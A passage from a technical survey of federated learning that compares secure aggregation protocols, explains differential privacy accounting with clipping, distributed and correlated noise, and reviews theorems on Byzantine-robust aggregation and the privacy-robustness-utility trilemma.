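| 2017 protocol | 4 | 4 | All but t clients | Fewer than t clients | Yes, with a fifth round, a key registry and a higher t |
| SecAgg+ | 4 | 4 | 5% in the example | 5% in the example | Yes, with a key registry or an honest key exchange |
| Turbo-Aggregate | 1 to each member of the next group | 1 per group, plus a final one | Just under 50% | Just under 50% | No |
| LightSecAgg | 3 | 3 | All but T + 1 clients | T clients | No |
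| Flamingo | 1 | 2 after setup | Part of the cohort and of the committee | A minority of the committee | Yes, with an extra round and a key registry |
| OPA | 1 | 2 | Any contributors; under a third of the committee, including colluders | Under a third of the committee, including dropouts | Yes, but the round may fail |
| Willow | 1 | 3 after 2 setup rounds | Any contributors; about half of the committee | Any contributors; a minority of the committee | Yes, with verifiers, but the round may fail |

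### The least that any protocol must send

Information theory shows how far such savings can go when security must hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Zhao and Sun were the first to study this problem with dropouts, according to *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026). In Zhao and Sun's model, a trusted party gives the users related random keys. The users upload masked updates, and some drop out. The server then announces whose uploads arrived, and those users send further messages that let it remove the masks, though more of them may drop out before doing so. The server may collude with up to T users, and everyone is honest-but-curious.

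Zhao and Sun found the least data users must send in each phase in the worst case. Their scheme and its successors, including LightSecAgg, require the designer to fix the maximum number of dropouts in advance. If fewer users drop out, the rest send more data than necessary, and if more do, the round fails.

Zhu and colleagues' scheme adapts to the number of users that actually drop out. They also removed the trusted party, as LightSecAgg had done, and allowed users who missed the upload to help remove the masks. If S of N users drop out while the server is removing the masks, the others together send

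$$\frac{N-S}{N-S-T}$$

times the length of one update. The reason for the denominator is that T of the answers may come from colluders, and these must reveal nothing about the combined mask by themselves. The other N − S − T answers must therefore supply its full length.

With 10 users and 2 possible colluders, if one user drops out, the nine remaining users each send a seventh of an update, for a total of 9/7, or about 1.29 update lengths. If five drop out, each remaining user sends a third, for a total of 5/3. The scheme can tolerate up to seven dropouts in this phase, at which point the total is 3 update lengths. An earlier scheme designed to survive seven dropouts would always require a total of 3, even if nobody dropped out.

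The scheme adapts to dropouts by having users send their information in instalments. In an example with 5 users, 2 colluders and updates of six values, each user's first message contains two values, the second contains one and the third contains three. If all five users respond, the server needs only the first message from each. If one drops out, it needs the first two messages, and if two drop out, it needs all three. The server tells the users to stop as soon as it has enough.

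Zhu and colleagues proved that no scheme can do better if at least one user drops out in this phase or more than T uploads arrived earlier. The optimum is unknown when nobody drops out in this phase and T or fewer uploads arrived. In the example with 10 users, that case would require eight or nine users to fail to upload and then all ten to respond.

The proof also shows that the server can never skip this phase, even if every upload arrives. If the uploads alone revealed the total, the server could unmask the total for everyone except one late user, wait for that user's upload, calculate the full total and subtract to find that user's update.

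Distributing the keys takes far more communication than removing the masks. With 10 users and 2 colluders, the users in the new scheme send one another key material totaling 90 times the length of one update before the round starts. The proven minimum is about 51 times, and in general the scheme sends at most twice the minimum. The 2017 protocol avoids this communication by using short seeds, which makes it secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

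Secure aggregation takes slightly more communication without a server. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, studied users who broadcast to one another and all want to learn the sum. If at least U users are sure to remain and any user may collude with T others, the task is possible only when U is greater than T + 1. Each user must first broadcast a message as long as its update and then a second one of 1/(U − T − 1) times that length. With nine remaining users and T = 2, the second message is a sixth of an update, compared with a seventh when there is a server. The second message is longer because every user who learns the sum may also be colluding, and already holds some of the keys.

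This result assumes that every user has a direct link to every other user. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation over Regular Graphs* (2026) examines networks with fewer links, in which each user learns only the sum of its neighbours' inputs.

### From formulas to real phones

Growth rates leave out constants, which can be large. The base-2 logarithm of 10,000 is about 13, but clients in the SecAgg+ example need about 300 neighbours. Bell-Clark and colleagues list similar growth rates for the server's work in Willow and Flamingo, yet the times they compare differ by a factor of more than 100. Researchers also differ in whose work they count. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou report that each OPA committee member's work grows only logarithmically with the number of clients, whereas Hafezi and colleagues count the whole committee's work and describe it as linear.

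Simulations usually fix the dropout rate in advance. The proof by So and colleagues that enough members of every group will remain depends on the assumption that each user drops out with the same probability. Real phones may drop out together, for example when many people in one time zone unplug them in the morning. The dropout rate also depends on the protocol, since a phone that must wait 15 minutes is more likely to leave than one that finishes in seconds. Comparing a slow and a fast protocol at the same 10% dropout rate therefore makes the slow one look better than it is.

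One-shot protocols shift part of this problem to the committee. Bell-Clark and colleagues want to support counts that take a week to collect, so committee members who created keys on the first day would have to be online again on the last. Their experiments measure the computing time and traffic of a 100-member committee, but not how many of 100 phones would come back online.

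## Differential privacy: limiting updates and adding noise

Differential privacy limits what the sum of the updates, or the model built from it, reveals about one person, which secure aggregation does not do. It adds enough random noise that the results would look almost the same if that person had not taken part.

### The definition

Suppose a randomised procedure M trains a model, and two datasets D and D′ differ only in one person's data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

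$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a result that has a 1% chance without someone's data has at most a 2.7% chance with it. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. The δ term allows for rare results whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of e^ε. Designers set it far below one divided by the number of people. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

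Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* that later calculations on a differentially private result cannot weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. They also advise stating exactly which datasets the guarantee compares. Some definitions compare a dataset with and without one person's data, while others compare it before and after replacing that data with someone else's. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same system has about twice the ε under the replacement definition.

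It matters even more whether the datasets differ in one record or in all of one user's records. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) argued that protecting single records is not enough for a keyboard, because one user may contribute thousands of training examples and type the same secret in several of them. If δ is 0, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per record becomes ε = 100 for a user with 1,000 records. They therefore defined neighbouring datasets as differing in one user's entire history, and later work on phones has mostly done the same.

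### Clip, sum and add noise

McMahan and colleagues turned federated averaging into a differentially private algorithm with these steps in every round:

1. Each client in the cohort trains on its own data and computes its update Δ.
2. The client clips the update. If its length exceeds a limit S, the client scales it down to length S.
3. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, to every value in the sum.
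4. The server divides by the expected size of the cohort, applies the result to the model and records the privacy loss.

The formula for clipping is

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

where ‖Δ‖ is the update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. With a limit of 1, an update of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). Its direction stays the same.

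After clipping, no user can change the sum by more than S, so the server can add enough noise to hide any one user's contribution. The noise multiplier is the standard deviation of this noise divided by S. Users with more data can still have more weight, but only up to a maximum, because the limit S has to hold for the weighted update.

A low limit S distorts the average by shrinking many honest updates, but a higher limit requires more noise. McMahan and colleagues found a suitable value by trial.

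The noise added to the sum does not depend on the number of users, so including more users in each round makes the average more accurate. On a dataset of 763,430 users, ordinary training with 100 users per round reached 17.5% accuracy at predicting the next word. Private training matched this accuracy with a noise multiplier of 1 and ε = 4.6, but needed an average of 5,000 users per round and about 60 times as much computation.

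### Counting the loss over many rounds

Every round releases another noisy sum, and a user who takes part repeatedly loses some privacy each time. Adding up the ε of every round gives a valid bound, but it greatly overstates the loss. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) allows a more accurate count. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every α greater than 1,

$$D_\alpha\big(M(D)\,\|\,M(D')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha$$

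Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Higher values of α give more weight to the results that most strongly suggest a person took part.

Two rules make ρ convenient. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives ρ = S²/(2σ²), and the values of ρ for successive rounds add up. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, also give a formula for converting ρ back to ε:

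$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With 10,000 users, a clipping limit of 1 and noise of standard deviation 5 on the sum, each user's privacy loss in one round is ρ = 1/50 = 0.02, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A user who takes part in 100 such rounds has ρ = 2 and an ε of about 15.6, whereas adding the ε values of the individual rounds would give 138. If the noise is independent from round to round, a user who takes part only once has ρ = 0.02 however long training lasts.

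The privacy loss is smaller still if the server picks the cohort at random and keeps its choice secret, because an observer can't tell whether a given user was in a given round. For a million users, about 1,000 of them per round, and a noise multiplier of 1, McMahan and colleagues calculated an ε of 1.17 after one round and only 1.28 after 1,000. But Kairouz and colleagues point out that the server knows who took part because it contacts the clients. These values can therefore hold against outsiders who see the model, but not against the server.

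A modest reduction in noise can make the privacy bound useless. In a simulation by Kairouz and colleagues with 1,000 clients per round, a noise multiplier of 0.5 gave an ε of about 10, and a multiplier of 0.3 gave 234. An ε of 234 allows almost any change in the probability of an output.

### Three places to add the noise

In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each user adds enough noise to protect the update before it leaves the device. In distributed differential privacy, each user adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the noisy updates.

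When the server adds up the users' independent noise, some of it cancels. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of users. If 10,000 users each add noise with a standard deviation of 5, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 5 × √10,000 = 500. To get a standard deviation of 5 in the sum, each user only needs to add noise with a standard deviation of 5/√10,000 = 0.05.

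| Type | Noise each user adds | Noise on the sum | What a user relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | 5 | The server |
| Local | 5 | 500 | Only the user's own device |
| Distributed | 0.05 | 5 | Secure aggregation and enough honest users |

These figures apply to each parameter separately. In a model with a million parameters, noise of 5 per parameter forms a random vector of length about 5,000. The sum of 10,000 clipped updates has a length of at most 10,000, which it reaches only if all the updates point in the same direction. Local noise would form a vector of length about 500,000, which is 50 times the largest possible sum.

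Distributed noise gives the same accuracy as central noise without requiring users to show the server an unprotected sum. But each user's share of the noise gives almost no protection by itself. An upload with noise of 0.05 has a ρ of 200 instead of 0.02, so the protection depends on secure aggregation. Users who collude with the server also weaken the protection, because they can reveal their shares of the noise for the server to subtract.

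### When users take their noise with them

When a user drops out, the sum also loses that user's share of the noise. If 10% of the 10,000 users leave, the noise on the sum falls to 0.05 × √9,000, or about 4.74, and ρ rises from 0.02 to 0.0222. If half leave, the noise falls to 3.54 and ρ doubles to 0.04.

When users drop out, the noise they would have added is missing, and the small privacy losses add up during training. In *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022) simulated 100 clients from records of when real phones were available, and chose users who came and went often. They planned for an ε of 6, but the missing noise raised it to 8.6 after 150 rounds on one image-recognition task and to 7.9 after 300 rounds on another. Stopping when the privacy budget ran out kept ε at 6, but accuracy was 19% to 29% lower than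 in training without privacy.

The easiest remedy is for every user to add more noise than would be needed if nobody dropped out. To allow for 10% dropouts, each of the 10,000 users adds 0.0527 instead of 0.05. If everyone stays, the total noise is 5.27, only slightly more than the 5 needed. With an allowance for 60% dropouts, it would be 7.9. Jiang and colleagues found that the right allowance depends on the task. Planning for 50% dropouts worked almost perfectly on their first task but noticeably reduced accuracy on the second.

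The server can also add the missing noise once it knows which users dropped out. Kairouz and colleagues note that this restores the privacy guarantee against outside analysts. It does not protect users from the server, which has already seen the sum with too little noise.

Jiang and colleagues therefore have users add excess noise in several pieces and remove the unnecessary ones later. Suppose there are four users, up to two may leave, and the total noise should have a variance of 1. Each user adds three independent noises with variances of 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6, which sum to 1/2. If two users leave, the noise from the other two has a variance of 2 × 1/2 = 1. If one leaves, the remaining three each let the server remove their 1/6 piece, which leaves 3 × 1/3 = 1. If everyone stays, all four also let it remove their 1/12 piece, which leaves 4 × 1/4 = 1.

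A user discloses a piece of noise by sending the short seed that generated it. The other users hold secret shares of this seed in case the user drops out before sending it. A malicious server might claim that fewer users dropped out than actually did, so that it could remove more noise. If the system allows for 60% dropouts, this could leave as little as 40% of the intended variance. To prevent this, every user signs the round number when uploading an update, and the others check the signatures before they disclose any seeds.

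### Noise in whole numbers

Secure aggregation adds whole numbers modulo a fixed R, but ordinary Gaussian noise can take any real value. A computer cannot represent such noise exactly, and rounding errors in generating it can break the privacy guarantee. Distributed noise therefore has to be generated as whole numbers.

Kairouz and colleagues use the discrete Gaussian, in which the probability of each whole number x is proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²). The updates must first be scaled up, because if each user in the example drew a whole number with σ = 0.05, practically every draw would be 0 and the sum would have no noise. Multiplying all values by 1,000 raises σ to 50, so the draws spread over many whole numbers.

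Each client then rounds its values at random, so 42.3 becomes 42 with 70% probability and 43 with 30% probability. This keeps the average correct but can lengthen the update. If the update becomes too long, the client rounds it again, because the noise must match the length after rounding. Finer steps reduce rounding errors but make the numbers larger, and a sum larger than R wraps around. To make this less likely, the clients apply a random rotation before rounding, which spreads an update's length over all its values, and the server reverses it at the end. In the experiments, 16 bits per value were enough to nearly match the accuracy of central noise.

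The sum of two discrete Gaussians is not quite a discrete Gaussian. If each has σ² = 3, the sum's probabilities differ from those of a true discrete Gaussian by at most one part in a trillion. The difference becomes significant when many users each add very little noise.

*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) avoids this problem with Skellam noise. A Skellam number is the difference between two draws from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls arriving in an hour. The sum of Skellam numbers is exactly another Skellam number, and standard software can generate them. The privacy loss is slightly higher than for Gaussian noise of the same variance, but the gap shrinks as the variance grows. In the paper's experiments, Skellam noise matched the accuracy of ordinary Gaussian noise.

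### Noise that later rounds cancel

Choosing cohorts secretly and at random reduces privacy loss, but this is hard to do with phones because the server has little control over which ones are available. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader (DP-FTRL), an alternative that works for any order of participation.

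In the simplest form of training, the model after any round is the starting model plus a multiple of the running total of all the summed updates so far. The noise in this total therefore matters more than the noise in any single round's sum. If each round adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 50 after 100 rounds.

DP-FTRL originally used tree aggregation. The server adds noise to the sum for each round, to the sum for each pair of rounds, to the sum for each group of four, and so on. The total after seven rounds needs only three noisy sums, for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7. But each round's data enters several sums, so each sum needs more noise. In a tree of eight rounds, every round enters four sums, which doubles the noise on each. The total after seven rounds therefore has more noise than it would with independent noise, 17 compared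 with 13. The tree does better over longer runs. With 1,024 rounds, the total after 1,023 has noise of about 52, compared with 160 for independent noise.

Tree aggregation is a special case of matrix factorization. If X lists the sums for each round, multiplying by a matrix A of ones and zeros gives the running totals. The designer splits A into two matrices, A = BC, and releases

$$B(CX + Z) = A(X + C^{-1}Z)$$

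where Z is independent noise. The right-hand side shows what the server does in practice. It adds fresh noise in each round and subtracts part of the noise from earlier rounds. Independent noise is the case in which C changes nothing.

Suppose the server subtracts half of the first round's noise in the second of two rounds. An observer who sees both results can combine them to learn more, so the fresh noise in each round has to rise from 5 to 5.59 to keep ρ at 0.02. The noise in the running total is then 5.59 after the first round and 6.25 after the second, compared with 5 and 7.07 for independent noise.

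### Why it matters when a user returns

That calculation assumes that each user takes part once. If the same user takes part in both rounds, the subtraction loses its advantage. Independent noise has to rise to 7.07 per round, which leaves noise of 10 in the final total. With the subtraction, the fresh noise has to rise to 9.01, which leaves 10.08.

Correlated noise spreads the trace of a user's update over later rounds. If the user takes part again before the trace has faded, the two traces overlap and reinforce each other. Taking part k times multiplies the noise needed by √k if the traces never overlap, and by up to k if they overlap completely. The guarantee therefore depends on the maximum number of times a user may take part and the minimum number of rounds in between.

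Daly and colleagues describe a keyboard model trained for 5,000 rounds. In Google's older system, a phone could take part up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart. The newer system collects all the data first, so it can schedule the data evenly. This reduced the maximum to three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The noise multiplier needed for the same zCDP guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

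Phones that connect at times the server does not control cannot follow such a schedule. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes a timer on each phone that prevents it from taking part again for, say, three days. The number of rounds in three days depends on how many phones are available, so the engineers know the actual separation in rounds only after training. Fixing the number of rounds instead could halt training for lack of eligible phones.

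This uncertainty affects the choice of matrix. Banded matrix factorization (BandMF) makes each trace end after a set number of rounds, so the traces of a user who stays away at least that long never overlap. It adds the least noise if the designers correctly guess how long users will stay away, but its performance drops quickly if users return sooner. It also needs enough memory for hundreds of noise vectors, each the size of the model.

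McMahan and colleagues use a buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) matrix instead. The server keeps a few fading totals of the noise it has already added and subtracts a fraction of each in the next round. About four such totals are enough, compared with around 11 vectors for tree aggregation. In a simulation with 2,052 rounds and ε = 2, BLT reached 23.1% accuracy at next-word prediction, BandMF 23.2% and the best form of tree aggregation 22.5%. Each user took part up to six times, at least 342 rounds apart. BandMF was given these exact numbers, an advantage it would not have on real phones.

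Counting repeated participation is easy to get wrong. Kairouz and colleagues corrected their published paper because they had overlooked in one theorem that a returning user can contribute more than once to the same sum in the tree. The corrected results for long training were less favourable to DP-FTRL.

### Limits of the guarantee

Differential privacy protects what is particular to one user, but not what many users have in common, which the model is supposed to learn. In the example, one user can move the sum by 1, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Fifty colleagues who all type the same unannounced product's code name could together move it by up to 50, ten times the standard deviation. The model may then learn the name, even though no single colleague's participation makes much difference.

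The guarantee also holds only if somebody adds the noise. With central noise, a dishonest server can leave it out or keep a copy of the sum without it. With correlated noise, the server must also keep track of who took part in each round and what noise it added before, as *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) points out. According to Daly and colleagues, phone owners in Google's older system could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on their devices, but they could not check what the server ran.

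Distributed noise only partly removes this dependence. When the server controls every other device in the cohort, as in the attack described earlier, only noise of 0.05 protects the one real user. Local noise would still fully protect that user, but it adds 100 times as much noise to the sum.

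## What theorems say about combining privacy and robustness

The noise that clients add to their updates protects their data from the server, but it also interferes with the server's defences against poisoning. Several theorems limit how well any robust aggregation rule can find bad updates among noisy ones.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five clients send one number each: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 100. The first four are honest, and their mean is 1.05. The mean of all five is 20.84, but the median is 1.1.

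In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which treat each parameter of an update separately. In the example, discarding the highest and lowest values leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the trimmed mean is also 1.1.

Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, selects one client's whole update. It scores each update by its total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the largest number of Byzantine clients it should tolerate, and picks the update with the lowest score. If the score included the distances to all the other updates, two attackers could defeat it. When one sends 100 and the other joins as a sixth client and sends 20.84, the second attacker's update lies exactly at the mean of all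 six, where the total squared distance is smallest, so the server would pick it. With the original five clients and f = 1, Krum's scores are 0.02 for 1.0 and 1.1, 0.05 for 0.9 and 1.2, and about 19,500 for 100, so it picks either 1.0 or 1.1.

MultiKrum, a common variant of Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, with bounds never worse than Krum's.

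If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, robustness can add only a small error. Yin and colleagues' formulas, without their constants, give an error of about 0.001 for 100 honest machines with 10,000 examples each, and 0.002 if 10% of the machines are Byzantine. A machine that learned alone would have an error of 0.01. For strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, the trimmed mean achieves this rate, and no rule can improve on it.

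### The price for unusual clients

Clients' data usually differs, and an honest client with rare data then looks like an attacker. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure of robustness that takes this into account. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible updates and every group S of n − f clients,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

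Here x̄_S is the group's average update. The rule's squared error may be at most κ times the variance within the group. This has to hold for every group of that size because any of them could be the group of honest clients.

With f Byzantine clients among n, κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for any rule. For example, suppose one of five clients is Byzantine, four clients send 0 and the fifth sends 1. If the four that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the Byzantine client could instead be one of those four. The honest clients' average is then 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875, so the rule's squared error, 0.0625, is a third of the variance, and κ must be at least 1/3.

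The table shows the values of κ that the proofs guarantee for 100 clients.

| Rule | 1 Byzantine client | 10 Byzantine clients |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Median | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 6.06 | 6.75 |
| Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing | 0.57 | 6.89 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The guarantees for the median and Krum hardly improve when there are fewer attackers, because both rules discard much of what honest clients send even if nobody attacks. *Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing as a remedy. Before the rule is applied, each update is replaced with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself. This greatly improves Krum's guarantee when attackers are rare, but with 10 attackers in 100 the proven guarantee is no better than without mixing.

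Differences between honest clients' data also limit training. Let G² be the largest average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean. If a fraction f/n of clients are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a final model whose squared gradient norm is below about (f/n)G², however long it trains. If all honest clients had identical data, G would be zero and this limit would disappear.

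### Guessing the number of attackers

Most robust rules need an estimate of f, the number of Byzantine clients, which is unknown in practice. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) proves that underestimating f can make the error arbitrarily large. For example, if two of five clients send 100 and the others send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, a trimmed mean that assumes f = 1 discards one value at each end and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 100, which gives about 34.

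Overestimating the number of Byzantine clients also increases the error. If a rule is designed to tolerate f̂ Byzantine clients and f of the n clients are Byzantine, its κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, this minimum is 0.125 if the designer estimates correctly and 0.8 if the rule is designed for 40. If no clients are Byzantine, designing for 40 still gives a minimum of 0.67.

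Choosing a new cohort every round makes it harder to guess how many attackers each round will include. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 20 clients at random, the average cohort contains two attackers, but about 4% of cohorts contain five or more. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that training can still be robust when only some clients take part in each round. The method clips the differences between successive gradients, which limits the damage from a round with many attackers.

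### How noise hides an attacker

Suppose updates have a million parameters, and each client clips its update to length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. The squared distance between two clipped updates is at most 4. On average, the noise adds 2 × 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 200 to that squared distance.

The server could correct for this if every client added noise. The increase varies by only about 0.3 from pair to pair, so the server could subtract 200 and still detect a difference of 4. But a Byzantine client does not have to add noise or clip its update. Suppose all honest clients have the same update before adding noise, and an attacker sends the opposite of this update, nine times as long. Its squared distance from each honest client is 10² + 100 = 200, the same as between two honest clients. Krum uses only distances, so it cannot distinguish the attacker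 from an honest client. If the server averaged the updates, this attacker would cancel out nine honest clients. A rule that compared the updates' directions would detect the attack, but only if honest clients' updates point in similar directions.

Noise of 0.01 is also far too weak to protect anyone by itself, since it gives a ρ of 5,000. The local noise of 5 in the earlier example gives a ρ of 0.02, but it would let an attacker hide an update of length 4,999.

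A trusted server can avoid this problem by applying the robust rule to the original updates and adding noise to the result. But it must add enough noise to hide the largest change that one client can cause, which may be much larger for a robust rule than for an average. Suppose 10,001 clients each send a number between −1 and 1, with 5,000 sending −1 and 5,000 sending 1. The remaining client's number is the median, so that client can move the median by 2 but the mean by only about 0.0002. Real updates rarely split this way, but differential privacy has to cover the worst case. Krum has a similar weakness, because a small change in one update can make it select a different client's update.

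### Do privacy and robustness add up?

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied clients that add noise because the server is honest-but-curious, in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*. They used Blanchard and colleagues' definition of robustness, which requires the combined gradient to point, on average, in roughly the right direction. Researchers usually prove that an aggregation rule meets this definition by showing that the standard deviation of the honest gradients is less than a certain fraction of the true gradient's length. For Krum with 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, Blanchard and colleagues' formula puts this fraction at about 1/21.

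Privacy noise makes this condition much harder to meet, because the noise's total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Each client can reduce the noise it needs by averaging over a larger batch, since each example then affects the average less. Guerraoui and colleagues showed that the batch size must grow with the square root of the number of parameters, or the tolerable share of Byzantine clients must shrink accordingly. For ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 25.6 million parameters, they calculated that each client would need more than 5,000 examples per batch. These requirements are for minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together. For Krum and the median, the batch size must also grow with the square root of the number of clients.

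They also trained a model with only 69 parameters, using 11 clients, five of them Byzantine. With batches of 50 examples, noise alone did little harm and the robust rule withstood the attacks, but the rule protected the model noticeably less well when clients also added noise. With batches of 500, training withstood the combination of noise and attacks.

Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A rule may work even when the condition fails, so the theorem does not prove that the combination is impossible.

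### The privacy-robustness-utility trilemma

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved a limit that applies to every algorithm, whatever rule it uses. There are n clients with m examples each, fewer than half of them are Byzantine, and the model has d parameters. The server is honest-but-curious, so each client must make everything it sends differentially private. The guarantee protects single examples, not a client's whole dataset. Apart from constants and logarithms, the training error is at least

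$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2}+\frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2}+\frac{f G^2}{n}$$

The first term is the error that privacy adds when all clients are honest. It grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with more clients or more examples. The middle term is the extra error from combining privacy with robustness. It is proportional to the share of Byzantine clients and, like the first term, quadruples when ε is halved. The last term is the error that remains with robustness alone. Weakening privacy does not reduce it, and adding examples per client reduces it only if that makes clients' data more alike.

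The proof of the middle term considers one client's dataset alongside f datasets that contain only −1 and n − f − 1 that contain only +1. A robust algorithm must be accurate whichever f clients are malicious, so its result has to reflect the one client's average to some extent. But differential privacy limits how accurately anyone can learn that average, and therefore how accurate the algorithm can be.

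With 10 Byzantine clients and a million parameters, the middle term is 1/100,000 of the first. It is therefore negligible for large models, provided the server uses a suitable rule, such as the smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) designed by Allouah and colleagues. SMEA measures the variance of every group of n − f updates in the direction where that group varies most, then averages the group with the smallest result.

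Simpler rules have weaker guarantees. For the coordinate-wise median, the known upper bound multiplies the middle term by d, which would make it 10 times as large as the first term in this example. An attacker can shift every parameter by an amount too small to stand out, and a shift of 0.01 in each of a million parameters adds up to a vector of length 10. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without stronger assumptions about the data, the errors of the median and the trimmed mean exceed the optimum by a factor of √d.

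SMEA is too slow for large systems. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, it would have to examine about 17 trillion groups of clients. A faster variant exists. The proof that the lower limit can be reached also assumes a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks do not have. For 100 clients with 10,000 examples each, the proof of the lower limit's first term requires an ε below about 0.006, much stricter than usual, while the proof of its middle term only requires an ε below 1.

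Allouah and colleagues argue that the 2021 result was too pessimistic because it relied on a restrictive definition of robustness. Their own bound suggests that when clients add the noise themselves, most of the lost accuracy is due to privacy alone, and attackers add little to the loss if the server can run a good enough aggregation rule.

### Why more noise can help with new data

The trilemma concerns how well a model fits its training data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) studied generalization error, the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. They found that this gap first grows and then shrinks as more noise is added.

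Their analysis measures how much replacing one training example can change the model, because a model that depends heavily on single examples generalizes poorly. Attackers can increase this dependence by observing the honest clients' updates, working out whether a certain example is present, and pushing the model in a direction that depends on the answer. A little more noise spreads out the honest updates, so the robust rule has to accept larger pushes. But if much more noise is added, the attackers can no longer tell whether the example is present, and the gap shrinks. The change occurs where ε is comparable to √ln(1/δ), which is about 3.7 for δ = 10⁻⁶, though the theorem does not determine the exact point.

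The mathematical results assume a convex loss function and the SMEA rule. The experiments used only seven clients because SMEA requires a lot of computation. The gap rose and fell as predicted for simple classifiers, and the results for a neural network were similar but harder to interpret.

A model that has learned almost nothing does equally badly on training data and new data, so a small gap does not mean that the model is good. Boudou and colleagues also note that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the range where more noise makes the gap larger.

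### Privacy as a defence

With a trusted server, differential privacy can itself limit poisoning. If replacing one user's data can hardly change the model, one malicious user can hardly change it either. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a guarantee that holds against any attack by a limited number of users.

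The guarantee applies to the model's average prediction over the randomness of training. Suppose the model trained without attackers gives its preferred answer a confidence of F_A and the next-best answer F_B. If δ is negligible, the preferred answer stays the same as long as the number of malicious users is below

$$K=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 and ε = 0.5, K is 2.2, so the prediction is safe against two malicious users. If ε could fall to 0.1 without affecting the confidences, it would be safe against ten. But stronger privacy requires more noise, which makes the model less certain. If the confidences became 0.6 and 0.4, K would be about 2.0, slightly less than at ε = 0.5. The best protection therefore comes from an intermediate level of privacy.

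Xie and colleagues tested this with 200 users and a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. At ε = 0.63, the model was 97% accurate without an attack, and they could certify some of its predictions against about four malicious users, or 2% of the total. They could certify against fewer malicious users when users' data was more varied.

The experiment used 1,000 trained models to estimate the average prediction. Each model uses the private data again, so simply adding up the privacy losses gives a total ε of 630. A single model would keep the ε of 0.63 but would give too little information about the average to certify predictions with confidence. The experiment therefore does not show a system with both the stated privacy and the stated robustness.

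### Privacy as a weakness

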